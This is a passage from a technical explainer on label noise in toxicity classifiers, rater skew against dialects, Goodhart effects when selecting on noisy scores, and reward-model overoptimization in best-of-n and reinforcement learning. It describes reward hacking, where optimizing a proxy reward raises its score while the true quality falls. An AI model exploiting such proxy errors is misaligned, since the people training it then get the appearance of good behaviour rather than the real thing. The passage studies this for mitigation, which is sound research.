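If the two error rates are equal and below 50%, the right-hand side is one half, so the best classifier is the same as it would be with perfect labels. With enough data, training would still find that classifier even if 40% of the labels were wrong. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) gives the same limit of one half for two classes.

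Unequal error rates shift the cutoff on *q*. If raters miss 30% of toxic comments and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, the classifier labels a comment toxic only when *q* is above 0.69, so it lets through many comments that are more likely toxic than not. Such lopsided errors are realistic. In the DICES conversations, the crowd's misses far outnumbered its false alarms, if the experts' labels are the target. An engineer who knows both error rates can restore the correct decisions by changing the cutoff on the classifier's score, in this example from 0.5 to 0.375.

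The guarantee for equal rates applies only to decisions at a cutoff of one half. The scores still move towards the middle, so with 20% of labels flipped, a platform that hides everything scoring above 0.70 hides only the kinds of comment for which *q* is above 0.83. The guarantee also applies only to the best possible classifier, which training may fail to find. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) describes a result by Long and Servedio that some common ways of training simple linear classifiers can do little better than random guessing, even when the errors are symmetric.

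A more serious problem for harm labels is that the formula assumes the same error rates for every comment. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimated that raters of online comments depart from their own usual answer about 12% of the time on average, but nearly 18% of the time on comments where raters split about 60 to 40.

Extra slips on borderline comments are less damaging than they sound, provided they go both ways equally often. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure what survives of the correct signal for each kind of text. For two classes, their measure is

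relative signal strength = (recorded share − ½) / (*q* − ½)

and it counts as zero when the result is negative. With slips in both directions at a rate of 18%, it is about 0.65. The recorded majority is still on the correct side, and by their bounds an engineer needs roughly 2.4 times as many labels for the same accuracy.

Rater errors can change the order of a classifier's scores if they are more common for some kinds of comment than others. Suppose 80% of insults of one kind are toxic, and 75% of insults of another kind are. If raters mislabel 20% of the first kind and 5% of the second, the classifier learns scores of 0.68 and 0.725, so the less toxic kind ranks higher. This affects selection by rank but not decisions made at a threshold of 0.5, because both scores are still above it.

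Errors that mostly go one way can destroy the signal. For friendly comments in the dialect, the recorded share is 0.60 when it should be 0, so the signal strength is zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that if a share *ε* of all items has a weak signal, no method that learns only from the noisy labels can guarantee an extra error rate below *ε*/2, however many labels it has. In the forum example *ε* is 8%, so the limit is 4%. A method could reach this limit by tossing a coin for each of those comments, but only if it were told which ones they were. Training as if the labels were correct adds an error rate of at most 8% in the long run, so in the worst case elaborate corrections can't do much better than no correction. Getting below the limit requires new information, such as labels from people who speak the dialect.

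Where label errors fall can matter more than how many there are. Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, argue that the worst errors are on items far from the true boundary between classes, because they create a new boundary where none should be. In their tests on artificial data, even small amounts of such noise lowered accuracy considerably. Mislabeling a friendly comment in an unfamiliar dialect is an error of this kind, since nobody in the target population finds the comment borderline.

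### Errors that nobody can locate

A classifier can also perform well on average while its users cannot tell which decisions are wrong. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions Under Label Noise*, call this a "lottery of mistakes". One of their examples is a test that misses one in ten cases of a disease affecting 10% of patients. Only 1% of the results are wrong, but any of the 91% of patients with a negative result could be a missed case.

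Regret here means a mismatch between the mistakes a model appears to make, judged by the recorded labels, and the mistakes it actually makes. An item's expected regret equals the probability that its recorded label is wrong, given what is known about the item. Better training can't reduce that probability, so an engineer can only relabel the item or leave the decision to somebody else.

Knowing the error rates doesn't solve this problem either. Natarajan and colleagues also proposed a corrected penalty, which makes the average penalty on noisy labels equal to the penalty on correct ones. Nagaraj and colleagues show that training a model this way amounts to assuming the single most likely answer about whether each label is wrong. The chance that all these assumptions are right falls towards zero as the dataset grows. For instance, if each of 1,000 labels has a 10% chance of being wrong, the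 most likely answer for every one is "correct", yet about 100 are wrong.

Nagaraj and colleagues instead generate many plausible versions of the correct labels, train a model on each, and count how often the models' predictions disagree with those labels. A person then reviews the items with frequent disagreement. The method, which they tested on clinical data, depends on a correct description of the noise. For harm labels, that description would have to include any skew the annotators share, which the labels alone don't reveal.

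### Whose ratings Perspective's scores match

Skew of this kind should be easier to detect than individual errors, because it affects a whole category of text. In 2019, two separate studies, one by Sap and colleagues and one by Davidson and colleagues, found that toxicity detectors falsely flagged text in African American English. In later work on raters' attitudes, Sap and colleagues note that raters for some of the datasets involved had received detailed definitions, and that raters for other hate speech datasets had been chosen for their liberal views. Neither precaution guarantees that raters won't misread a dialect in the same way.

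In the same work they examined Perspective, a widely used commercial toxicity classifier from Jigsaw. They took its scores for the 571 posts from their second rater study and correlated them with the ratings of different groups of raters. For attitudes, they split the raters at the average. These are their main results, all for ratings of how racist a post was:

| Posts | Group whose ratings matched the scores better | Difference in correlation | *p*-value |
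|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | Raters with stronger racist beliefs | 0.12 | 0.056 |
| African American English | Women | 0.22 | below 0.001 |
| African American English | Raters who believe in one correct English | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| African American English | Raters with traditional values | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| African American English | White raters | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The results for race and racist beliefs were not quite statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The correlations for anti-Black posts were also low, at 0.29 for raters with stronger racist beliefs and 0.17 for the rest.

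Sap and colleagues conclude that Perspective seems to underestimate the toxicity of anti-Black posts in a similar way to raters with racist beliefs. Correlations can't establish this, because subtracting 0.2 from every score would make the classifier much more lenient without changing any correlation. Showing underestimation would require comparing the level of the scores with the level of the ratings.

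These differences could have other causes. Raters who reject racist beliefs may have given nearly all the anti-Black posts high ratings, which would leave little variation for any score to correlate with. If a group rates more consistently, its ratings will also correlate better with almost any score, which might explain the result for women. Finally, Perspective predicts toxicity in general, whereas these ratings were about racism.

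Sap and colleagues call the analysis a pilot study. Its results are compatible with a classifier that has learned its raters' skew, and the pattern for language purists and traditional raters would be expected if the people who labelled the training data disliked nonstandard English. The 2019 findings are more direct evidence of harm to users, because they concern harmless text that detectors flagged. Companies can retrain commercial systems at any time, so neither result is strong evidence about later classifiers.

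### Measuring a classifier against individual people

Engineers usually test a toxicity classifier against majority labels, which leave out the judgments of outvoted raters, though those raters may resemble many of a platform's users. By this standard, the problem looks nearly solved. The best published models reach a ROC AUC of about 0.95 on a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

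Gordon and colleagues wanted to know how many people would agree with each of a classifier's decisions. Comparing the decisions with every single rating would exaggerate the disagreement, because some ratings are slips. They therefore tried to recover each rater's "primary label", the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same comment many times without remembering earlier answers. Their method, the disagreement deconvolution, has four steps:

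1. They measure how often raters contradict themselves. The Jigsaw dataset contains 100,696 labels from raters who judged the same comment more than once. On comments that split raters about 60 to 40, two answers from one person differed 29.1% of the time.
2. They convert this into a flip rate *p*, the chance that a single answer departs from the rater's primary label. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is a departure, which has a probability of 2*p*(1 − *p*). Setting that equal to 0.291 gives *p* = 0.176.
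3. They remove the expected departures from the recorded shares. With two possible answers, the corrected share is (recorded share − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*), which reverses Natarajan and colleagues' equation for equal error rates.
4. They draw ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and test the classifier against all of them.

If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, the formula in the third step raises their share from 60% to about 65%. The paper's worked example has 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and 18% set aside as departures, which gives nearly the same ratio of toxic to not toxic. Most of the disagreement on such a comment is therefore stable, and asking the same people again would not resolve it.

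Gordon and colleagues applied the method to a public classifier and to a hypothetical one that always predicts the majority label. In the table, precision is the share of a classifier's "toxic" decisions that match the labels, and recall is the share of "toxic" labels that the classifier catches.

| | Real classifier, against majority labels | Real classifier, against primary labels | Perfect majority prediction, against primary labels |
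|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 | 0.734 |
| Precision | 0.527 | 0.514 | 0.774 |
| Recall | 0.827 | 0.499 | 0.494 |

The most informative number is the recall of 0.494, which means that about half of all stable "toxic" opinions are about comments that the majority finds acceptable. Predicting the majority more accurately would not bring a model closer to those opinions. The result depends on the task. When people judge which meaning of a word a sentence uses, a model that predicts every majority label correctly matches 99.7% of primary labels.

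The perfect majority predictor doesn't always have the highest possible ROC AUC, although Gordon and colleagues describe its scores as the highest any classifier could achieve. This imaginary classifier answers only yes or no, so it gives the same score to a comment that 5% of people find toxic and one that 45% find toxic. A classifier that scored comments by those percentages would rank them better and could have a higher ROC AUC. No classifier can exceed the majority predictor's accuracy, however, when a platform has to make a single decision for everyone, such as whether to hide a comment.

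The size of the correction depends heavily on the flip rate. For datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues estimate this rate by predicting each rater's answers from those of similar raters. On the Jigsaw data, this estimate averages 16% instead of 12%, which raises the ROC AUC of the perfect majority predictor from 0.734 to 0.806. They also tested the correction on 577 comments that some raters had judged at least three times, taking each rater's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction removed only part of the effect of raters' slips, moving ROC AUC 35.5% closer to its value on those labels and accuracy 27.4% closer.

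The method can't correct for a skewed pool of annotators. An annotator who misreads a dialect the same way every time is consistent, so the deconvolution treats the misreading as a stable opinion. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may not represent the people a classifier will affect.

Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, report a much smaller gap between predicting individual ratings and predicting majority votes. Their system predicts when an online community's moderators will disagree. They tested the underlying model on about 16,000 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each with five ratings. The model reached a ROC AUC of 0.88 and 82% accuracy on individual ratings, compared with 0.92 and 87% on majority votes.

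These figures don't contradict the fall to 0.73, because Koshy and colleagues gave their model the identity of each rater. Their model can therefore predict "toxic" for one person and "not toxic" for another, whereas Gordon and colleagues tested a single prediction against everybody. The two studies also used different comments and different definitions of a toxic rating. A platform that shows all its users the same page is in the situation Gordon and colleagues describe.

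Even the five-point difference in accuracy is partly due to "toxic" answers being rarer among majority votes (21%) than among individual ratings (29%). A program that always answered "not toxic" would be right about 79% of the time on majority votes and 71% on individual ratings, and the model avoids about 38% of that program's errors in both cases. The gap in ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on how common toxic comments are, suggests that majority votes are still somewhat easier to predict.

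Koshy and colleagues then trained a model on a narrower task, in which crowdworkers applied a Reddit community's written rule against rudeness and hostility. Its accuracy was 73% on individual judgments and 77% on majority votes. This model had only 3,280 labelled comments to learn from, compared with about 80,000 comments with five ratings each for the toxicity task, which may have hidden any gain in the raters' predictability from clearer instructions.

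## How selecting on a noisy score inflates it

When a platform hides the top 1% of comments by harm score, the scores of those comments overstate how harmful they are, even if the errors across the whole forum average zero. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and under some assumptions a simple formula gives its size.

### The formula

Write a score as X + Z, where X is the target judgment and Z is the error. Z covers everything in the score that isn't the target: slips, individual reactions, pool skew and whatever the classifier got wrong in training. An appendix to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, proves that the average target judgment among all items with a given score is

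E[X | score] = E[X] + (score − E[X] − E[Z]) × reliability

E stands for an average over all items, and reliability is the share of the score's variance that comes from the target judgment:

reliability = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The formula follows from ordinary regression. The best straight line for predicting X from the score has a slope equal to the covariance of X with the score, divided by the variance of the score. If the error Z is independent of the target X, the covariance is Var(X), because Z contributes nothing to it, and the variance of the score is Var(X) + Var(Z). The slope is therefore the reliability. The line passes through the point given by the mean score and the mean of X, which gives the rest of the formula.

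Suppose comments on a forum have an average target judgment of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, the errors in their scores average zero, and the reliability of the scores is 0.6. A comment that scores 8 is 6 points above average. Comments with that score have an average target judgment of 2 + 6 × 0.6 = 5.6, so on average the other 2.4 points are error.

The proof requires X and Z to be independent and X to have a normal distribution (the bell curve). Z must either be normally distributed too, which makes the formula exact, or stay within a very narrow range, which makes it a close approximation. For other distributions, the formula still gives the best straight line, but the true averages can be far from that line.

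### Selecting harder when half the variance is error

Let X and Z both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the reliability is 0.5.

| Items selected | Average score | Average target judgment | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 2.38 |

On average, half of a selected item's distance from the mean score is always real, so the gap between its score and its true harm widens as selection gets stricter. Selecting for low scores has the same effect. If a system generates 16 answers and releases the one with the lowest harm score, that answer's score is on average 2.50 points below the mean, but its true harm is only 1.25 points below.

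Selection still works in this example, because the top 1% are more harmful than the top 10%, but a perfect score would work better. The 1% of items with the highest target judgments average 2.67, and selecting on the noisy score reaches 71% of that, which is the square root of the reliability. The selected items are therefore less extreme than their scores suggest, and some more harmful items are left out. Using the formula to lower expectations corrects only the first problem.

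### Three raters who all say "harmful"

Labels from a few raters are far from normally distributed. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 comments, the target is the share of people who would call a comment harmful. That share is 10% for 9,000 mild comments, 50% for 900 contested ones and 90% for 100 clearly harmful ones. Three raters, drawn at random from the same people, judge each comment.

| Raters who say "harmful" | Score | Expected number of comments | True average share |
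|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 6,674 | 11% |
| 1 of 3 | 33% | 2,527 | 15% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 605 | 36% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 194 | 63% |

On average, more than a third of people would not object to a comment that raters unanimously judged harmful, though a moderator who keeps only these comments might think everyone would. Of the 194 unanimous comments, about 73 are clearly harmful, 112 are contested and 9 are mild. A clearly harmful comment has a 73% chance of a unanimous verdict and a contested one only 12.5%, but the original pool has nine times as many contested comments. With more raters per comment, fewer contested comments would get a unanimous verdict.

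The error here comes entirely from asking three people instead of everybody, since these raters made no mistakes and had no skew. The example also shows how far off the formula can be when its assumptions fail. The reliability is 0.35, so the formula predicts a true share of 44% for unanimous comments, well below the real 63%. The true shares are nothing like a bell curve, with most clustered at 10% and a few much higher. The spread of the error also depends on the comment, because three raters vary more on a 50% comment than on a 90% one.

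### Skew that depends on the content

If a rater pool is half a point too strict about everything, that half point is part of E[Z]. It raises every score equally, so it doesn't change which items rank highest, and a developer who learns of it can subtract it. Skew that varies with the content raises some scores more than others, so it is part of Var(Z). Selecting high scores then favours the items whose scores the skew raised most, as with any other error.

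In the earlier example with normal distributions, a tenth of the comments might be in a dialect that raters misread, which adds one point to their scores. These comments would make up about 25% of the top 10%, 39% of the top 1% and 52% of the top 0.1%, even though they are no more harmful than the rest. If a platform hid only the highest-scoring 0.1% of comments, perhaps to be cautious, just over half of the comments it hid would be in the dialect.

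Skew of this kind also inflates reliability estimates based on rater agreement. Suppose the target judgments have a variance of 1, the content-dependent skew adds 0.5 and the raters' individual errors add another 0.5. The reliability is 0.5, but an estimate from rater agreement gives 0.75 because it counts the skew as signal. For an item scored three points above average, that estimate would predict a true value 2.25 points above average, when the right figure is 1.5.

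### Heavy-tailed error

Since the reliability is never negative, the formula implies that a higher score always means a higher target judgment on average. This simple form of regressional Goodhart reduces the gain from stricter selection but can't turn it into a loss. That conclusion depends on how often very large errors occur.

In the example with normal distributions, suppose one comment in 1,000 also triggers a classifier fault that adds 10 points to its score, and that these faults are unrelated to harm.

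| Items selected | Average target judgment without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | about 0 |

Nearly all comments in the top 0.1% have the fault, and these are no more harmful than a random sample. A developer who tried cutoffs of 10% and 1% would see the results improve and might reasonably tighten the cutoff further.

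Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A heavy-tailed distribution is one whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the error is independent of the target, sufficiently regular and heavy-tailed, and the target's own tail is clearly lighter. Then, as the selection cutoff rises, the average target judgment of the selected items approaches the average for all items. If the error's tail is light enough, as with a normal distribution, and the target has no upper limit, the selected items' average target judgment instead rises without limit.

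The difference comes from the most likely way to reach an extreme total. When the true value and the error are both normally distributed, two moderately large values are more likely than one enormous one, so high scores contain some of each. When the error is heavy-tailed, an extreme score most likely comes from a single enormous error. The word "catastrophic" in the paper's title means only that selection achieves nothing, because independent error can't make the selected items worse than average.

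Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the fragments of text that language models read) and 16,000 chatbot-written texts, then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The rewards for the chatbot's texts looked roughly normal, but one model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. The search found no enormous rewards. This is reassuring, although they measured the distribution of rewards rather than errors and could search only a tiny part of all possible texts.

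They suggest that a bounded reward prevents the problem in training. A bound doesn't prevent it when items are selected by rank, because squeezing every score into the range from 0 to 1 leaves their order unchanged. A filter that removes the top 0.1% removes the same comments with or without the bound.

Whether the errors are independent of the target judgment matters at least as much as the tails. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the target judgments follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Items with a target judgment between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other items have no error. Stricter selection eventually stops raising the average target judgment of the selected items. An item measured without error scores 6 only if its target judgment is 6, which is extraordinarily rare, while an item between −1 and 1 can score 6 if its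 error is large enough. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of the average. The limit is 1, because among the items with errors, those with target judgments just below 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but their point holds. If every item had errors with a standard deviation of 2, the average would rise without limit, so making the score more accurate for extreme items makes strict selection worse.

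Harm labels show a mild form of this pattern. Gordon and colleagues estimated that raters depart from their usual answer more often on comments that divide people. The contested comments that received unanimous verdicts did so in much the same way.

### What happens when the true score is known

Testing any of this with human raters is expensive, because measuring the true score of each selected item takes many ratings. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its score as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, then trained much smaller reward models, known as proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then selected on a proxy's score and checked the gold model's score for the result.

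They selected in two ways. Best-of-*n* generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, step by step, so that its answers earn higher proxy scores. To measure how far either method has moved from the original model's answers, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 for *n* = 1,000 and 10 for *n* = 60,000. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed two curves:

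best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* (α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score at first rises almost linearly with *d*. As *d* grows, the β term slows the rise, and under the first curve the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still fitted when they later tested it up to *n* = 60,000.

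One of their sample questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results for single questions vary erratically, and the curves describe only averages. The gold model makes mistakes too. That doesn't affect the experiment, which defines the gold score as the truth, but it matters to anyone applying the results to human judgments.

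Gao and colleagues point out that simple regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall in the gold score, because their formula for it allows only an increase. They attribute the slower rise at the start, the gap between the proxy's slope and α, to regressional Goodhart. They expect the later fall to be mainly extremal Goodhart, because hard selection reaches answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the proxy's errors depend on true quality, so that whatever earns an answer an undeserved high score also tends to make it worse. The two explanations are compatible. Kwa and colleagues also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the public ones they tested.

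This experiment had no rater noise. The training labels always marked the answer that the gold model scored higher as the better one, so every label was correct by definition. The researchers had tried drawing the labels at random in proportion to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier. The proxies' errors came from too little data and too small a model, and these were enough to produce overoptimization, so a developer with perfect raters would still face it.

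With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but using 8,000 different ones gave much better results.

Larger proxies also did better, and β shrank smoothly as they grew. A penalty that kept reinforcement learning close to the original model did not raise the gold score reached at a given divergence, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues also used their curve to predict the effect of repeatedly gathering new judgments and training a new proxy during optimization. If α and β stay the same in each round, this reduces the loss from the β term but does not change the regressional part. They did not test that prediction.

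### Wrong labels and ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, added label noise to this design. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and in one version of the training data they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels at random. They chose 25% because human raters in studies of this kind typically agree 60–75% of the time. Two raters who each independently mislabel 25% of pairs would agree on 62.5% of them (0.75² + 0.25²), so the simulated noise corresponds to agreement near the low end of that range.

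The researchers trained five proxies on identical data. Only the random starting values of each proxy's scoring layer and the order of the training examples differed. They then combined the five scores of each answer in three ways:

- the mean of the five;
- the lowest of the five, which they call worst-case optimization;
- the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, in the form of the variance of the five scores times a constant (0.5 in the main best-of-*n* experiment).

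The best-of-*n* experiments went up to *n* = 12,500. None of the three combinations overoptimized with correct labels, and only the mean did with noisy ones. All three still ended well above the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious combinations reduced overoptimization but needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model to stop it completely. Single proxies needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

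A cautious score works when the five proxies make different mistakes. The following invented scores for three answers, where higher means less harmful, show when it helps:

| Answer | Five proxies' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one proxy is badly wrong | 4.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 | 1.30 | 0.2 | −0.01 | 0.4 |
| B: all five are wrong in the same way | 1.2, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.1 | 1.20 | 0.2 |
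| C: all five are nearly right | 0.9, 0.8, 1.0, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.9 |

Selecting on the mean picks A, and selecting on either cautious score picks B, which is even worse. No way of combining these five scores could reveal the problem with B, because the proxies' scores for B are closer together than their scores for C.

Raters who share a skew produce answers like B. In the invented forum where they label 60% of the friendly dialect comments toxic, five models trained on their labels would all score those comments at about 0.6, so the variance would be close to zero. Disagreement between models shows where the labels leave the score undetermined, but it can't show that the labels are wrong. Random flips are therefore the most favourable kind of label noise for an ensemble, because they give similar items conflicting labels, which makes the models' scores vary.

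Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more cautious conclusion with preferences from human raters. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and then trained each one five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models for every task and size. The 25 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data but disagreed much more about answers that best-of-*n* had selected. Given 16 candidates, two reward models with different pretraining ranked different answers first more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

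Reward models with the same pretraining also overrated each other's top-scoring answers, giving them higher scores than reward models with different pretraining did. The ensembles in the experiments by Coste and colleagues all started from a single pretrained model, so their members may have been less independent than five separately pretrained models would be.

In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, ensembles whose members had different pretraining did better than ensembles whose members shared it, and both did better than single reward models. Some errors remained in all three. Training for factual accuracy produced summaries that were too short, training for summary quality produced summaries that were too long, and training for helpfulness led to overuse of formulaic answers. We can't tell from the study how many of these errors began with the raters. People may have preferred longer summaries,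 or the models may have learned length as a shortcut from preferences about content, and the ensemble doesn't correct the error in either case.

### More realistic noise

Researchers now usually simulate disagreement between raters by flipping a fixed share of labels at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this a standard protocol and uses it to represent human labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random flips represent only the noisy labels well, because they affect every pair with the same probability, while subjective labels differ between groups and between subjects. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) similarly notes that in real preference data, complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement.

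Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used noise that at least depends on the item. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and in the noisy version of the data it prefers answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(score of *b* − score of *a*))

The label is nearly random when two answers are almost equal in quality, and almost always correct when they clearly differ. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% were wrong. That is a larger share than in the experiment by Coste and colleagues, but the errors may well do less damage because most are on pairs that hardly differ.

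The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and, for each proxy, looked for the *n*, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. This peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with and without noise. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would double the logarithm and raise its square root by only 41%.

They also derived this growth mathematically, as the most any method could achieve in a simplified model, and proved that noise of this kind doesn't change the curve's form. The noise can still lower the curve, so similar shapes don't show that it had no effect. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to the number of comparisons or its square root. For the smallest proxy, they barely distinguish the predicted curve from a plain logarithm, which fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy.

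Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences to future work. Their noise is more realistic than random flips but still independent across pairs, so more data averages it out. They don't model a rater pool that consistently prefers the wrong answer on one subject.

### Accuracy says little about selection

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning the share of test pairs in which it prefers the same answer as the raters. If the score is the truth plus independent normal error, accuracy would be all they need. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derive the relation as an integral and solve it numerically, but it also has a simple form:

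reliability = sin²(π × (accuracy − ½))

| Accuracy on random pairs | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.21 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 85% | 0.79 |
| 95% | 0.98 |

A model that picks the better of two answers 75% of the time therefore loses half of its apparent gain under selection. A small drop in accuracy can also mean a much larger drop in reliability. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that making half of the training labels arbitrary lowered a reward model's average accuracy on a common benchmark from 0.843 to 0.757, which it calls "moderate degradation". If the benchmark's pairs were random and the errors normally distributed, reliability would have dropped from 0.78 to 0.52. The pairs are not a random sample, so these figures only indicate the size of the effect. Accuracy held up relatively well on the benchmark's safety questions, perhaps because those preferences are clearer, but it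 might not hold up on borderline cases where raters disagree about harm.

Wen and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome of selection. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the truth, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the true gain from optimizing the proxy with the gain from optimizing the truth directly. More accurate proxies generally did better, with a rank correlation between accuracy and outcome of 0.75 for best-of-*n* (*n* = 1,280) and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

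Some pairs were far from the relation that independent normal error predicts. The true score hardly fell, even under strong selection, when it came from the model trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy when it came from a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped. Wen and colleagues attribute this to other kinds of Goodhart effect. A model trained on flipped labels may also have learned peculiarities that no proxy could reproduce, which would make it a poor source of true scores.

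A simpler reason to expect a loose connection is that accuracy averages over ordinary pairs, while selection depends on the few items with extreme scores. The classifier fault that affects one comment in 1,000 changes only about 0.2% of pairs and lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, which no ordinary test would detect, but it removes the entire benefit of selecting the top 0.1%.

Tests on items closer to those that selection will reach should therefore predict the outcome better. Wen and colleagues found some support for this when they varied the quality of the answers in the test pairs. For reinforcement learning, which selects more aggressively, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the pairs compared top answers with middling ones, while for best-of-*n*, pairs of middling and poor answers were better predictors. Testing with five answers per prompt instead of two also improved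 the predictions slightly.

Random errors in the test labels also make a score look less reliable than it is. Suppose a reward model agrees with 70% of human labels, and 15% of all the human labels are random errors. The model's accuracy against the correct labels is then about 79%, and its reliability is 0.61 rather than the 0.35 calculated from 70% accuracy. Shared skew has the opposite effect. When the same pool of annotators labels both the training and the test data, the mistaken judgments a model has learned to copy count as correct, so its measured accuracy makes the score look safer to select on than it is.

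## What happens when text is filtered or generated by toxicity score

In the reward model experiments, a gold model supplied the true score of every selected item. With real toxicity scores, researchers have to ask people to read the selected text. If regressional Goodhart applies, those readers should on average find text removed for a high score less toxic than its score indicates, and text released for a low score more toxic than its score indicates.

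Calibration complicates this prediction because it pulls uncertain scores towards the average. Jigsaw calibrates Perspective's scores as probabilities, so about 70% of texts that score 0.7 should be toxic. If the calibration were perfect, texts selected by score would be as toxic on average as their scores predict. But calibration holds only for text like the text used to calibrate the classifier, and Perspective was trained on comments from online forums.

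### Three ways to detoxify a language model

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried three ways of making a language model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic:

- Training filter: they removed web documents with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, and trained new models on the remaining 85%, 57% or 22%.
- Output filter: the model wrote up to four continuations of a prompt. The filter released the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified.
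- Steering: while the model was writing, a small classifier read its internal state and pushed it towards words with lower predicted toxicity.

Each model generated 25 continuations for each of thousands of prompts. The table gives the share of prompts for which Perspective scored at least one continuation above 0.5.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87% | 44% | 16% |
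| Training filter at 0.05 | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| Steering | 76% | 25% | 5% |
| All three | 8% | 1% | 0% |

The researchers then had 49 raters judge 300 continuations for each version of the model, with at least three raters per continuation. They chose more high-scoring texts than a random sample would contain. Detoxification lowered both the average human rating and the average Perspective score.

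Among continuations that still had a Perspective score above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the interventions became stronger. After strong detoxification, most of these high-scoring texts were false positives. The result for all three methods combined means little because only three texts in that sample scored above 0.75.

### Regression to the mean or a faulty classifier

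Detoxification makes high toxicity scores less reliable, even if the classifier has no particular fault. When most of the toxic text is gone, harmless texts that happen to score high make up a larger share of the remaining high-scoring texts.

The size of this effect depends on how rare toxic text becomes. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, raters found about 10% of the original model's continuations toxic, and about 3% after the strictest training filter. If toxic and harmless texts each keep their usual spread of scores, a score of 0.85 that meant an 85% chance of toxicity at the 10% rate would mean 60% at the 3% rate and 33% at a 1% rate. The 10% and 3% come from only 200 texts per model, so the estimates are rough, but they show that regression to the mean could account for a large part of the mismatch.

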